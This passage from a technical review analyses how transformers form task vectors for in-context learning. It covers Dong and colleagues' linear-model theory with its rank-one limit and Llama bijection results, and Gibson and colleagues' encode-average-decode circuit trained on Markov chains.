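The entry of $S_\ell$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is the weight with which position $k$ attends to position $j$. The first term compares the inputs at the two positions. The second, $P_\ell$, contains weights that depend only on the positions, so the network can learn a rule such as "each output token attends to the token two places before it". The matrix $M$ stops any token from attending to the blank.

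These equations assume that the value matrix has the form $\mathrm{diag}(A_\ell, B_\ell)$ and the query-key matrix the form $\mathrm{diag}(C_\ell, 0, P_\ell)$. These forms, which Dong and colleagues imposed, prevent a layer from mixing the two halves of a token or letting position and content interact. They are modelled on the weights that Ahn and colleagues had found for prompts without separate tokens.

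### Joining each input to its output

A gradient step needs the products $y_i x_i^\top$. Attention of this kind can form such a product only if $x_i$ and $y_i$ are in the same token, which is how von Oswald and colleagues wrote their prompts. In a real prompt, they are in separate tokens.

Theorem 1 deals with this problem for prompts of pairs, without arrows. It assumes that the inputs are normal with covariance $\Sigma$ and the rows of $W$ are normal with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Under these assumptions, the training loss has critical points at which

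- $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are multiples of the identity,
- $C_\ell$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and
- $P_\ell$ repeats the same $2 \times 2$ block for every demonstration, with a separate block for the query.

In the first layer, the repeated block makes the two tokens of each demonstration attend to each other, so both can hold the pair. The query's block copies $x$ into the blank. The prompt then has the same form as von Oswald and colleagues' prompts, and the other $L-1$ layers perform the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

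A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. Training that started exactly there would not move, but the theorem does not show that training from a random start would reach that point, or that the point has the lowest possible loss. It could be a saddle point, where moving the weights in some direction would still lower the loss.

### What the arrows receive

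With arrows, the blocks grow to $3 \times 3$. In Theorem 2 the position table has the form

$$P_\ell = \mathrm{diag}(I_N \otimes \Lambda_1, \Lambda_2) + I_{N+1} \otimes \Lambda_3 + G \otimes \Lambda_5,$$

where $\otimes$ places a scaled copy of the second matrix at every entry of the first. The $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ blocks join inputs to outputs as before. The $\Lambda_3$ term rescales each arrow by a constant, which has no effect in the first layer because the arrows are still zero. The last term sends the demonstrations to the arrows. The entry of $G$ in row $j$ and column $i$ is the weight of demonstration $j$ at arrow $i$, and $\Lambda_5$ has only two nonzero entries, $\alpha_1$ for the input token and $\alpha_2$ for the output token. After the first layer, arrow $i$ holds

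$$z_i = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 X\beta_i \\ \alpha_2 Y\beta_i \end{bmatrix},$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the $N$ inputs and outputs, and $\beta_i$ lists the weights of the demonstrations at that arrow.

Such a blend can act as a demonstration because the task is linear. Since $Y = WX$, it follows that $Y\beta = W(X\beta)$, so the blended output is the correct answer to the blended input. Take $W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ and two demonstrations, (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (2, 0). The following weights are one possible choice for the three arrows, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$:

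| Arrow | Weights on the two demonstrations | Blended input | Blended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2/3, 1/3 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Second demonstration | 1/3, 2/3 | (0.33, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33) |
| Query | 2/3, −2/3 | (0.67, −0.67) | (−1.33, 0.67) |

Multiplying any blended input by $W$ gives the corresponding blended output. The weights can be negative, so an arrow token may hold a difference between demonstrations. The argument is much weaker for word pairs, because it requires a relation such as "opposite of" to be nearly linear in the network's internal vectors.

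Each vector in the table contains separate sums of the inputs and outputs, and a later layer multiplies the two totals. This product contains only as much information about $W$ as one demonstration. The average in the previous section approaches $W$ as demonstrations accumulate because each input is multiplied by its own output before adding.

The proof of Theorem 2 limits how strongly the theorem supports the conjecture. In the June 2025 text, Dong and colleagues find critical points in a smaller set of weights that leaves out the blend term $G \otimes \Lambda_5$. The theorem holds because this set lies inside the larger set that allows blends. But the theorem establishes only that the larger set contains critical points, and the ones found in the proof have no blends.

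### Different blends at different arrows

Proposition 3 goes further and describes the weights at the minimum of the loss. It covers two layers and standard normal inputs, and it assumes that the first layer only moves information according to position ($C_1 = 0$). The second layer then takes one gradient step and treats the arrows as extra demonstrations. Its estimate of $W$ is, up to scale,

$$\hat W = a\,YX^\top + b\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} (Y\beta_i)(X\beta_i)^\top .$$

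The first term comes from the joined pairs and the second from the arrows. Multiplying out a blend produces useful terms such as $y_1x_1^\top$ but also cross terms such as $y_1x_2^\top$, which pair an output with the wrong input. The cross terms average to zero over random inputs, so they only add noise.

According to the proposition, at any minimum the query has zero weight in every arrow, and the $N$ rows of weights for the demonstrations are orthogonal and have equal norm, that is, $\sum_i \beta_i\beta_i^\top = \lambda I$. The cross terms then cancel when the second layer adds up the arrows. The weights in the table above satisfy this condition with $\lambda = 1$, and the three products add up to $y_1x_1^\top + y_2x_2^\top$.

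Dong and colleagues infer that different arrows are likely to hold different blends, which gives the network a richer set of examples. The inference is reasonable, since at most two arrows can have the same weights if $\lambda$ is not zero. But the condition also allows solutions with no blending. For example, each demonstration's arrow could hold a copy of that demonstration while the query's arrow, where Hendel and colleagues found the task vector, stays empty. The condition also holds with $\lambda = 0$, when every weight is zero.

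Substituting the condition into $\hat W$ gives $(a + b\lambda)\,YX^\top$. A network without blends can reach the same estimate by changing $a$, so the arrows do not lower the loss. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this, and their trained models do equally well on prompts with and without arrows. If training favours the blends, it would have to be for some reason other than accuracy on complete prompts.

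### Spare copies for lost tokens

Their reply is that blends help when the network loses some of its tokens. They add a form of dropout, a training method that randomly deletes parts of a network's activity. Here it deletes whole tokens, and each one survives with probability $p$. The best weights, up to an overall scale, then minimise

$$c_1\sum_{j,i} g_{ji}^4 + c_2\sum_j\Big(\sum_i g_{ji}^2\Big)^2 + c_3\sum_i\Big(\sum_j g_{ji}^2\Big)^2 + c_4\,\lVert GG^\top\rVert_F^2$$

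with the sum of squared weights held at 1. The constants are never negative and depend on $p$ and the other weights of the network. The first term discourages large individual weights, and the next two discourage putting too much of the total on one demonstration or on one arrow. The last favours orthogonal rows. With no deletions only the last term matters, which brings back Proposition 3. With deletions, the weights spread out over the arrows. If a demonstration disappears after the first layer has run, the blends still contain some of it.

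By the loss formula in the proof, adding small blends to a network that has none lowers the loss whenever $p$ is below 1, but the improvement is slight. For 11 demonstrations in four dimensions, with one token in ten deleted and the query always kept, the error is 0.383 without blends and 0.377 with evenly spread ones, where guessing zero gives 1. If each arrow just copies one demonstration, the error is 0.378, so nearly all of the gain comes from having a spare copy rather than from mixing. The gain is small partly because joining inputs to outputs already leaves a copy of each pair at two positions.

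Most large language models read text in one direction, so Dong and colleagues require $G$ to be upper-triangular, which prevents any arrow from using a later demonstration. The weights at the last arrow then decay from the most recent demonstration to the earliest. This is probably because the first demonstration can appear in every arrow, while the last can appear only in its own and the query's, and so needs a larger weight in both. The constraint is slightly looser than real causal attention, since the diagonal of $G$ lets an arrow use the output that comes right after it.

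Developers do not always train language models with dropout. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb the signal in a similar way, but they do not derive this. The comparison seems doubtful because the proposition assumes that tokens are deleted at random, and neither operation does this.

### What trained models do

The theorems do not establish whether training finds these solutions, so the researchers trained linear transformers with one to three layers on four-dimensional regression with 5 to 30 demonstrations. They kept $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ as multiples of the identity and initialized the position tables randomly. For each setting they trained 40 models and reported the lowest error as an approximation to the true minimum.

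The learned position tables closely matched the predicted structure. They had repeated blocks for pairs and, for triplets, an additional pattern from the arrows, with nearly orthogonal rows in $G$. This is better evidence for blends than Theorem 2 because nothing forced the position tables into that form, but it covers only models in which the other weights already had the predicted shape.

The errors also fit the account of joining. An $L$-layer model on pairs or triplets had lower error than an $(L-1)$-layer model on joined tokens, but higher error than an $L$-layer model on those tokens. The first layer mostly joins tokens, but it also transforms the inputs, and Dong and colleagues compare this transformation to half a step of gradient descent.

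They then repeated the patching experiment of Hendel and colleagues, taking the vector from the final arrow after the first layer and normalising both the vector and the output. Averaged over prompt lengths, the error was about the same as with one ordinary demonstration. The theory predicts this because a sum of independent normal inputs with fixed weights is also normal. Apart from its length, the sum has the same distribution as a single input, so even a blend of 30 demonstrations should do no better than one. If the arrow had stored the average of the products, the error would have been lower.

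However, the patching test can only detect a narrow kind of success. It used matrices of the form $W = w_1w_2^\top$, so every output is a multiple of $w_1$. The layers cannot change that direction and normalisation removes the length, so the network only has to get the sign right. With one random demonstration in four dimensions, the estimate $yx^\top$ gives the right sign about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of $W$ is related to a limit on what one demonstration can represent, which the next section discusses.

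A separator in the prompt does not guarantee a clean task vector in less restricted models. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks and found that task vectors emerged under certain conditions, but the models could also encode the task weakly or spread it across more than one place.

### Evidence from a Llama model

Dong and colleagues looked for the same steps in a pretrained Llama model by computing saliency scores for its attention. The score of a link between two positions estimates how strongly the answer depends on that link. It is the absolute value of the attention weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, summed over heads.

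In layer 10, each output token was mainly connected to the input and output of its own demonstration, which resembles joining. In layer 12, the final arrow was connected to all the output tokens, which resembles blending. Inserting a task vector worked best at layer 13, the next layer. Joining before blending makes sense, although the theory puts both steps in one layer.

One would also expect the pattern in layer 12 from any kind of pooling. The links would look the same if MLPs first turned each demonstration into a complicated nonlinear summary and the arrow then averaged the summaries. Saliency therefore supports the claim that the arrow collects information from all demonstrations, but it does not show whether the arrow blends the demonstrations themselves or averages something computed from them.

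Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a similar sequence, in which the model first forms a local task vector at each demonstration's answer. In some tasks these vectors merge into one global vector, but in categorisation tasks they do not. A single blend at the last arrow therefore does not describe what pretrained models do in every task.

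In a second measurement, Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time and recorded how much the task vector changed. Later demonstrations had more influence, and the trend closely followed the weights they computed from the dropout formula. The formula's constants come from the small model and have no known values in Llama, so only the general shape of the curve can be tested. Many other mechanisms could also give recent demonstrations more influence, and a vector can be sensitive to a demonstration without being a linear function of it.

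### Simplifications and replies

Several assumptions separate the model from a language model, and Dong and colleagues discuss most of them.

In the main analysis, every token can read every other token except the blank. Each arrow can therefore blend the whole prompt, and all arrows contribute equally to the answer. In a language model, only the last arrow can see every demonstration. The researchers accept that arrows do not contribute equally in practice, and they attribute this to causal attention, which their theory does not capture. When Hendel and colleagues put the vector for one task into a prompt demonstrating another, changing the last arrow alone was usually enough to change the task.

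The position table is another strong assumption. It has a separate weight for every pair of positions because each position gets its own one-hot code (a vector with a single 1). With 30 demonstrations there are 93 tokens, so the table has 8,649 entries, while $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ have 16 each. The table fits only prompts of that length, whereas a language model uses the same weights for short and long prompts. The authors adopted one-hot codes to keep the analysis tractable.

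Keeping inputs and outputs in separate halves of the vector is less of a problem. In an extension, Dong and colleagues put both in the same half and show that the first layer can still join them by moving each input to the position of its output. The vectors still need $2r$ dimensions, but large models have more than enough. This theorem covers only input-output pairs, so it doesn't show what happens at the arrow tokens.

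The blank at the end of the prompt is also artificial, since a language model produces its answer at the last arrow. However, any linear transformer that uses the blank has an exact equivalent without it, which uses two heads and vectors twice as long. One head can then form the task vector while the other makes the prediction.

The two halves also help explain why, when researchers passed task vectors through a model's decoder in 2023, the top words often came from the task's set of possible answers. According to Dong and colleagues, the decoder uses the output half of the vector, which in a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs. That fits many of the words, but not the "English" and "translate" that Hendel and colleagues found for French-to-English translation, since a weighted sum of the demonstrated translations should not produce them.

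## What one blended example cannot represent

If an inserted task vector acts as one demonstration, the network has to infer the whole task from a single pair. In a linear model, one pair determines very little of the matrix $W$. Dong and colleagues used this to predict which tasks a task vector would fail on. The vectors failed on most of those tasks in Llama-7B, but it is much less clear that they failed for the predicted reason.

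### One pair gives one output direction

Inserting the vector into a prompt that contains only the query $x$ gives the linear model the tokens

$$\begin{bmatrix} x & X\beta & 0 \\ 0 & Y\beta & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Once $x$ is in the blank, the second layer takes its gradient step with a single demonstration, $X\beta$ → $Y\beta$. Up to scale, its estimate of $W$ and its answer are

$$\hat W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top, \qquad \hat y = (X\beta \cdot x)\; Y\beta.$$

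The factor $X\beta \cdot x$ is a single number, so every answer is a multiple of $Y\beta$, and the query changes only the answer's length and sign. One blended example can therefore represent only a rank-one matrix.

A matrix that swaps two coordinates shows what goes wrong. Take $W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ and the demonstrations (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0), with weights $p$ and $q$. The blended input is $(p, q)$, the blended output is $(q, p)$, and

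$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} pq & q^2 \\ p^2 & pq \end{bmatrix}.$$

Matching $W$ would require $p^2$ and $q^2$ to both be 1 and $pq$ to be 0, which is impossible. With equal weights, every matrix entry is the same, and both inputs give an answer halfway between the two correct ones. With all the weight on the first demonstration, the model gets (1, 0) right and answers zero for (0, 1). For random inputs, even the best rank-one matrix leaves half of the squared error.

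Dong and colleagues add that the limit also holds for deeper models. In the solutions they analyse, each layer only adds multiples of the columns in the lower half of the prompt, and $Y\beta$ is the only nonzero column there. Extra layers can make the multiplier a more complicated function of $x$, but the answer is still a multiple of $Y\beta$.

This probably explains why their synthetic patching test used only matrices of the form $w_1w_2^\top$, which one demonstration can represent. Because of this choice, the test never showed the failure on a full-rank matrix in the one setting where the theory applies exactly.

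### Mapping there and back

Dong and colleagues looked for language-model tasks that a rank-one map provably cannot do. Their bijection tasks combine a one-to-one mapping with its inverse, so the prompt might be "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" and the right answer "d". Their Proposition 4 states that a rank-one matrix $W$ can send a nonzero vector $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

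Every output of $W$ lies on one line, and both $x$ and $y$ are outputs, so $y = tx$ for some number $t$. Then $x = Wy = tWx = ty = t^2x$, which gives $t^2 = 1$. Conversely, $xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ sends $x$ to itself, and its negative swaps $x$ and $-x$.

Dong and colleagues interpret the two exceptions as copying, where the output equals the input, and antonyms, where the output is roughly the input's negative. They therefore expected task vectors to fail on two-way tasks in general but succeed on these two.

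### Results on Llama-7B

They followed the patching procedure of Hendel and colleagues, with ten demonstrations in each extraction prompt. The query never appeared in the extraction prompts. Their general procedure uses five trials of 50 test prompts each, and the reported accuracy is for the layer where insertion worked best. The table lists accuracy for ordinary in-context learning first, then for the task vector.

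| Task | Both ways | One way | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| English, French | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
| English, Italian | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 |
| English, Spanish | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 |
| Present, gerund | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Present, past | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
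| Present, past perfect | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 |
| Singular, plural | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| Copy a letter | 1.00 / 0.98 | | |
| Antonym | 0.83 / 0.73 | | |

The clearest result is for letter case, where the model performs the two-way task perfectly from the prompt but the task vector gets about half of the answers right. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Dong and colleagues still say that task vectors fail on high-rank mappings.

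The other seven pairs are harder to interpret because ordinary in-context learning gets worse too. On present and past tense, it falls from 0.98 and 0.99 on the one-way tasks to 0.52 on the two-way task, even with all ten demonstrations available. Averaged over the eight pairs, in-context learning falls from 0.92 on the one-way tasks to 0.69 on the two-way tasks, while the task vector falls from 0.85 to 0.42. The full model has no rank-one limit, yet its drop is more than half as large as the vector's.

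A vector that always applied the mapping perfectly in the same direction would score 50% on the two-way tasks, and six of the eight results are below that. Dong and colleagues describe the results as close to random guessing, which they put at 50%, but guessing would score far lower because the model can produce any token.

### Does rank explain the failures?

Dong and colleagues' formula implies that a rank-one map cannot do the *one-way* tasks either, which they do not discuss. If every answer lies on the line through $Y\beta$ and a linear decoder picks the highest-scoring token, the decoder can pick only two tokens, one for each sign of the multiplier. Such a model would get at most 2 of 26 letters (8%) right when converting to uppercase, while the task vector got 91%. It would do no better at copying the alphabet, where the task vector got 98%.

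Proposition 4 covers one pair at a time, which is the only reason it seems to separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. A rank-one matrix can turn "a" into "A" or copy "a", but it cannot swap "a" and "A". It can do none of these for the whole alphabet. The successes on easy tasks must therefore depend on something outside the linear model, most likely what the later layers already store about letters and words. In that case, the vector only has to indicate which operation to apply.

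When the later layers do most of the computation, the two-way failures may have causes other than a limit on rank. For example, the vector may not specify a direction. The demonstration "a → A" fits both "convert to uppercase" and "swap the case", so a network with one such example cannot tell which is meant. This ambiguity would limit a single demonstration even without any restriction on rank. It also fits Dong and colleagues' report that, for letter case, the vector often produces the right letter in the wrong case. A rank-one map would instead produce the same one or two letters for every query.

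The direction explanation also predicts both exceptions, because copying and antonyms are the same task in either direction. For antonyms, "happy → sad" and "sad → happy" are examples of the same rule, and both words are adjectives. The rank explanation could account for antonyms only if their internal vectors were close to exact negatives of each other. This seems unlikely, since words like "hot" and "cold" have a lot in common, but it would be easy to measure.

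Alternatively, the vector may act as a fixed shift. Suppose the network keeps a copy of the query and represents a lowercase letter as $g + c$ and its uppercase form as $g - c$, where $g$ identifies the letter and $c$ is a case direction shared by all letters. Adding $-2c$ then converts every lowercase letter to uppercase, adding $2c$ does the reverse, and adding nothing copies the query. No fixed shift can do the two-way task of switching each letter to the opposite case, because the sign has to depend on the query. This explains the letter and copy results, but not the antonyms.

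The same representation shows how much the impossibility result depends on the architecture. If $c$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $g$, the matrix $I - 2cc^\top$ swaps the case of every letter. The identity $I$ copies the query, and the remaining term has rank one. A single blended demonstration could supply that term by weighting the lowercase inputs positively and the uppercase ones negatively, so that the letters roughly cancel. This cannot work in Dong and colleagues' linear model because the output half of the blank starts at zero, but later layers of a language model could add the correction to the query's own vector.

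### Evidence that vectors can lose the rule

Measurements of function vectors make a loss of direction plausible. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the function vector of a whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the same heads produce when they can attend to only one demonstration. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925. If a two-way prompt works in the same way, "a → A" would contribute something like an uppercase vector and "B → b" a lowercase one. Their sum would lie between the two and might not contain a rule for choosing between them. Wang and colleagues also found that the heads give more weight to examples that identify the task unambiguously, but in a two-way task no single example does so.

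A forum post, *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check*, describes a related failure in Llama-3.2-3B. Each task was to move forward by a fixed number of months, so a shift of three turns "March" into "June". When the prompts used only four different months, the model still learned the shift from the prompt, but the extracted vector did something else. In the most extreme case, 95% of its answers were the month just before or just after the query, split almost evenly. The vector still tripled average accuracy, from 0.08 to 0.26, because a neighbouring month is the right answer or close to it for a few of the shifts, so average accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The post recommends naming the most likely rival task and counting how often the output matches that task and how often it matches the intended one.

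### Adding more vectors

If rank were the main obstacle, several different vectors ought to remove much of it, since each blended pair can add one to the rank. Dong and colleagues tried this by replacing the hidden state at every arrow of a prompt with a few demonstrations, using a vector from a separate ten-demonstration prompt for each arrow. The standard method replaces only the last arrow. On the two-way tasks in Llama-13B, the results were:

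| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Last arrow only | Every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add between one and two points, about as much as the standard deviation between trials. In Pythia-12B they add less than one point. Dong and colleagues call the gains modest but consistent and attribute their size to causal attention, which gives the last arrow the most influence. If that explanation is right, the gains are weak evidence that rank limited the single vector.

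In these experiments with Llama-13B, a task vector without demonstrations scored 85% on grammar tasks, while one ordinary demonstration without a vector scored 56%. The scores were 74% and 58% for translation, and 51% and 45% for the two-way tasks. A vector built from ten examples therefore usually scores higher than a single example. This fits the new name, "representative demonstration", better than the synthetic regression result, where the two performed about equally.

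### How to separate the explanations

Letter case is the best task for a decisive experiment because the full prompt gives perfect accuracy. The most informative test would train one vector directly, by gradient descent on two-way examples, and insert it at the same layer. If the trained vector scored close to 1.00 on letters left out of its training, a single vector could specify the two-way rule, and the fault would lie in how the network blends its demonstrations. If it also stayed near one half, the later layers probably cannot get a query-dependent rule from a fixed vector. In either case, the researchers should record whether each wrong answer is the right letter in the wrong case or a different letter.

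Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, ran part of this experiment on GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL, two older models with 0.8 and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks came from Dong and colleagues' set, but Jhingran treated each direction as a separate task, so the two-way test has still not been replicated. Extracted task vectors scored 0.10 or less on every task, even though a single direction had worked well in Llama-7B. Jhingran also trained one fixed vector per task, a method from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025). In GPT-2-large, these vectors scored between 0.42 and 0.82 on word pairs not in the training data. For these tasks, most of the failure therefore came from extraction, not from using a single vector.

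Jhingran nevertheless interprets the results as support for the rank limit, and treats even one-way word mappings as too high in rank for a fixed vector. A strict version of that claim is hard to reconcile with the trained vectors. They inflected more than half of a list of unseen verbs, and a rank-one map could not do that. Even on antonyms, its worst task, the trained vector scored 0.42, compared with 0.70 for ordinary in-context learning.

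Another of Jhingran's results may help explain why Llama's in-context learning fell on the two-way tasks. When GPT-2-large had to turn past-tense verbs into the present, its accuracy was 0.18 with ten demonstrations and 0.62 with the trained vector, so the model could perform the operation, but the demonstrations usually failed to elicit it.

Jhingran's main method replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network that computes an update from the query's hidden state and a summary of the demonstrations. It beat the trained vector on seven of nine tasks, all except plurals and antonyms. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, reached a similar conclusion without training anything. They show that the output of any attention head is exactly

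$$u = w\,u' + b,$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not see the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and $b$ is what it reads from the demonstrations. Adding a fixed vector can reproduce $b$ but not the rescaling of $u'$, which depends on the query. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over a set of examples and applied both to new queries. In four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this was the best method overall on eight tasks. Ordinary task vectors already recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations on word tasks and conversion to uppercase, and the fixed-vector methods fell short on tasks that require several steps of reasoning about the input.

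Longer tasks may also need more than one vector simply because they consist of several operations. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov et al., 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks and found that complex tasks relied on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. A two-way mapping is a small case of this, with one subtask for each direction and the query determining which one applies.

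## A trained circuit that encodes, averages and decodes

The theories so far analyze what a restricted network could compute. Gibson and colleagues instead trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on Markov chains and worked out which of its connections produce the predictions. The network has softmax attention with one head per layer, an MLP after each attention layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. When the training sequences came from a small set of fixed chains, it learned to compress each sequence into a task vector, which the researchers could trace from the input to the prediction.

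Park, Lubana and colleagues introduced the task in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) and found that a mixture of four simple algorithms could reproduce such a network's predictions. The circuit described here carries out one of the four, task retrieval from transitions, and is easiest to see when the number of chains $K$ is small, such as 32.

### Four steps

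The network has read the states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and has to predict $s_{n+1}$.

1. Attention 1 looks one position back. At position $i$ it copies the previous state into the residual stream, which then holds the pair $(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. MLP 1 turns each pair into an embedding $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. Attention 2 spreads its weight over the whole sequence and averages the embeddings into one vector, $\varphi_n$.
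4. MLP 2 combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state $s_n$ and produces the probabilities of the next state, $\psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$.

The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, and $\psi$ is the function that applies it to the query. The current state reaches MLP 2 separately, through the output of MLP 1 at the last position. The last pair also enters the average, but makes up only about $1/n$ of it.

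Gibson and colleagues call the whole circuit a "task recognition head", a confusing name because the circuit spans two attention layers and two MLPs. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses "task recognition" for the work of individual attention heads in pretrained language models.

An average is enough for this job because evidence about a chain adds up over transitions. If $T^{(k)}(\tau \mid \mu)$ is the probability that chain $k$ moves from state $\mu$ to state $\tau$, then, leaving out the first state,

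$$\log p(s_{1:n} \mid k) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \log T^{(k)}(s_i \mid s_{i-1}).$$

If each transition's embedding had one entry per chain, holding $\log T^{(k)}(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$, the average embedding would therefore contain each chain's log-likelihood divided by the number of transitions. This would take 128 entries for 128 chains, twice the width of the residual stream. But ten states form only 100 possible pairs, and every log-likelihood is a weighted sum of the pair counts, so 100 numbers are always enough, and fewer will do if small errors are acceptable.

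Averaging discards the length of the sequence. Six changes of state in eight transitions give the same average as 75 in 100, although the longer sequence is much stronger evidence. The network could recover the length if the first position, which has no previous state, had an unusual embedding, because that embedding's contribution to the average would shrink as $1/n$.

### Why the embedding has to be nonlinear

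MLP 1 is necessary because attention alone can only add a linear function of the previous state to a linear function of the current one. For example, chains A and B have the same two states, but A changes state with probability 0.8 at every step and B with probability 0.2. The linear code below marks the previous state in its first two entries and the current state in the last two.

| Transition | Linear code | Change of state | Share in chain A | Share in chain B |
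|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 → 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 → 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 → 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Averaged over a long sequence, the linear code is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both chains, because each entry of the average is the frequency of one state and both chains spend half their time in each state. Any linear code loses the pairing between states in this way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

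The "change of state" column isn't a linear function of the two states. It averages 0.8 in chain A and 0.2 in chain B, so the average identifies the chain. If a sequence has six changes in eight transitions, chain A is $4^{6-2} = 256$ times as likely as chain B. If the current state is 1, the best prediction then gives state 2 a probability very close to 0.8.

In linear regression, the product $y\,x$ played the same role as this column. Blending inputs and outputs separately, as Dong and colleagues propose for arrow tokens, would fail here if the weights were equal. The average previous state and the average current state are practically the same in a long sequence, and this pair fits both chains.

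The circuit needs two layers because it has to form the pairs before it can pool them. When Gibson and colleagues trained a one-layer version, neither of the two strategies that depend on transitions appeared.

### Tracing the connections

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so one can draw the network as a graph with a connection from each block to every later one. Gibson and colleagues also split each attention layer into the two vectors it compares to get a score and the average it outputs. This gave 23 connections.

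They ran the network on 512 sequences and saved the vector that passed along each connection. They then reran it with one connection ablated, replacing its vector with the average over the batch. This removes what varies between sequences and keeps what is constant. They measured a connection's importance by how much ablating it changed the output probabilities. They kept only the connections above a threshold and ablated all the others at once to see whether the remaining circuit could perform the task by itself. Finally, they removed or added connections one at a time.

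In the network trained on 32 chains, the surviving connections were the ones in the four steps above. Removing any of them made the predictions worse, and adding others helped little. The attention weights independently support this circuit. Attention 1 put nearly all its weight on the previous position, while attention 2 spread its weight over many positions and did not favour those that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

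In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, however, the small circuit performed poorly alone, and each added connection improved it only slightly. Gibson and colleagues link the extra connections to values of $K$ above a threshold of about 94, but the network trained on 64 chains needed them too. The four steps therefore describe networks trained on few chains well but those trained on many only partly.

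### Does the vector carry the task?

In the clearest test, a patching experiment, the researchers ran the network on sequences from chain B and saved the output of attention 2 at every position. They then ran it on sequences from chain A, replacing its own attention 2 outputs with the saved vectors. Its predictions came closest to those of an ideal predictor that infers the chain from the B sequence and applies that chain's table to the current state of the A sequence. This is what one would expect if the vector carries the task and the current state arrives separately.

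This test covers the whole predicted distribution, whereas Hendel and colleagues could only check whether a patched language model gave the expected word. The patch also worked in the networks with 64 and 128 chains, where the small circuit had performed poorly. A similar patch at attention 1 worked in networks that identify the chain from state frequencies alone, so task vectors are not limited to networks that use transitions.

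The researchers also projected task vectors from many sequences onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. Early in training the vectors formed diffuse clouds, and later they separated into one cluster per chain, for up to 128 chains. The clusters show that the vectors contain information about which chain produced a sequence, but not that the network uses it, so the patch is stronger evidence.

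The other measurement was the mutual information between the task vector and the identity of the chain, which is the number of bits of information the vector carries about which chain generated the sequence. Its maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 5 bits for 32 chains, and it rose towards that maximum during training. Gibson and colleagues estimated it indirectly. They fed the network all 100 two-state sequences to read off the embedding of each pair, then calculated how the average of 128 such embeddings would vary between sequences. The calculation treats this average as normally distributed and successive transitions as independent draws, although the transitions are in fact dependent. They left out the network with 64 chains, where the estimate fell late in training, and they suspect that their method caused the fall.

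### Which chain, or which transitions?

The patching result does not establish what the vector contains. The vector could hold the posterior over the $K$ chains, or a compressed record of the transition counts from which MLP 2 computes the posterior. Both would produce the same patched predictions.

To tell them apart, Gibson and colleagues trained two linear decoders on the task vectors, one to identify the chain and the other to reproduce the sequence's transition statistics. The raw scores would be hard to interpret alone, because a vector suited to one goal will contain some information about the other. They therefore trained a simple averaging model for each goal to find the best achievable score, then measured how well its vectors worked for the other goal. They count a task vector as encoding the chain or the statistics only if it scores higher on that goal than the vectors trained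 for the other one.

The transformer's vectors never passed this test for transition statistics. They passed it for chain identity only when $K$ was small enough for the width of the network, so only the results for smaller $K$ support the conclusion that the vector represents the posterior. That conclusion is also limited to what a linear decoder can read, whereas MLP 2 is nonlinear.

The patching comparison suggests that the vector holds the whole posterior over chains, not just the most likely chain. The ideal predictor weights all the chains, and the comparison covers every position, including early ones where several chains still fit. A vector that held only the most likely chain would probably have matched less well there, although the researchers did not test this.

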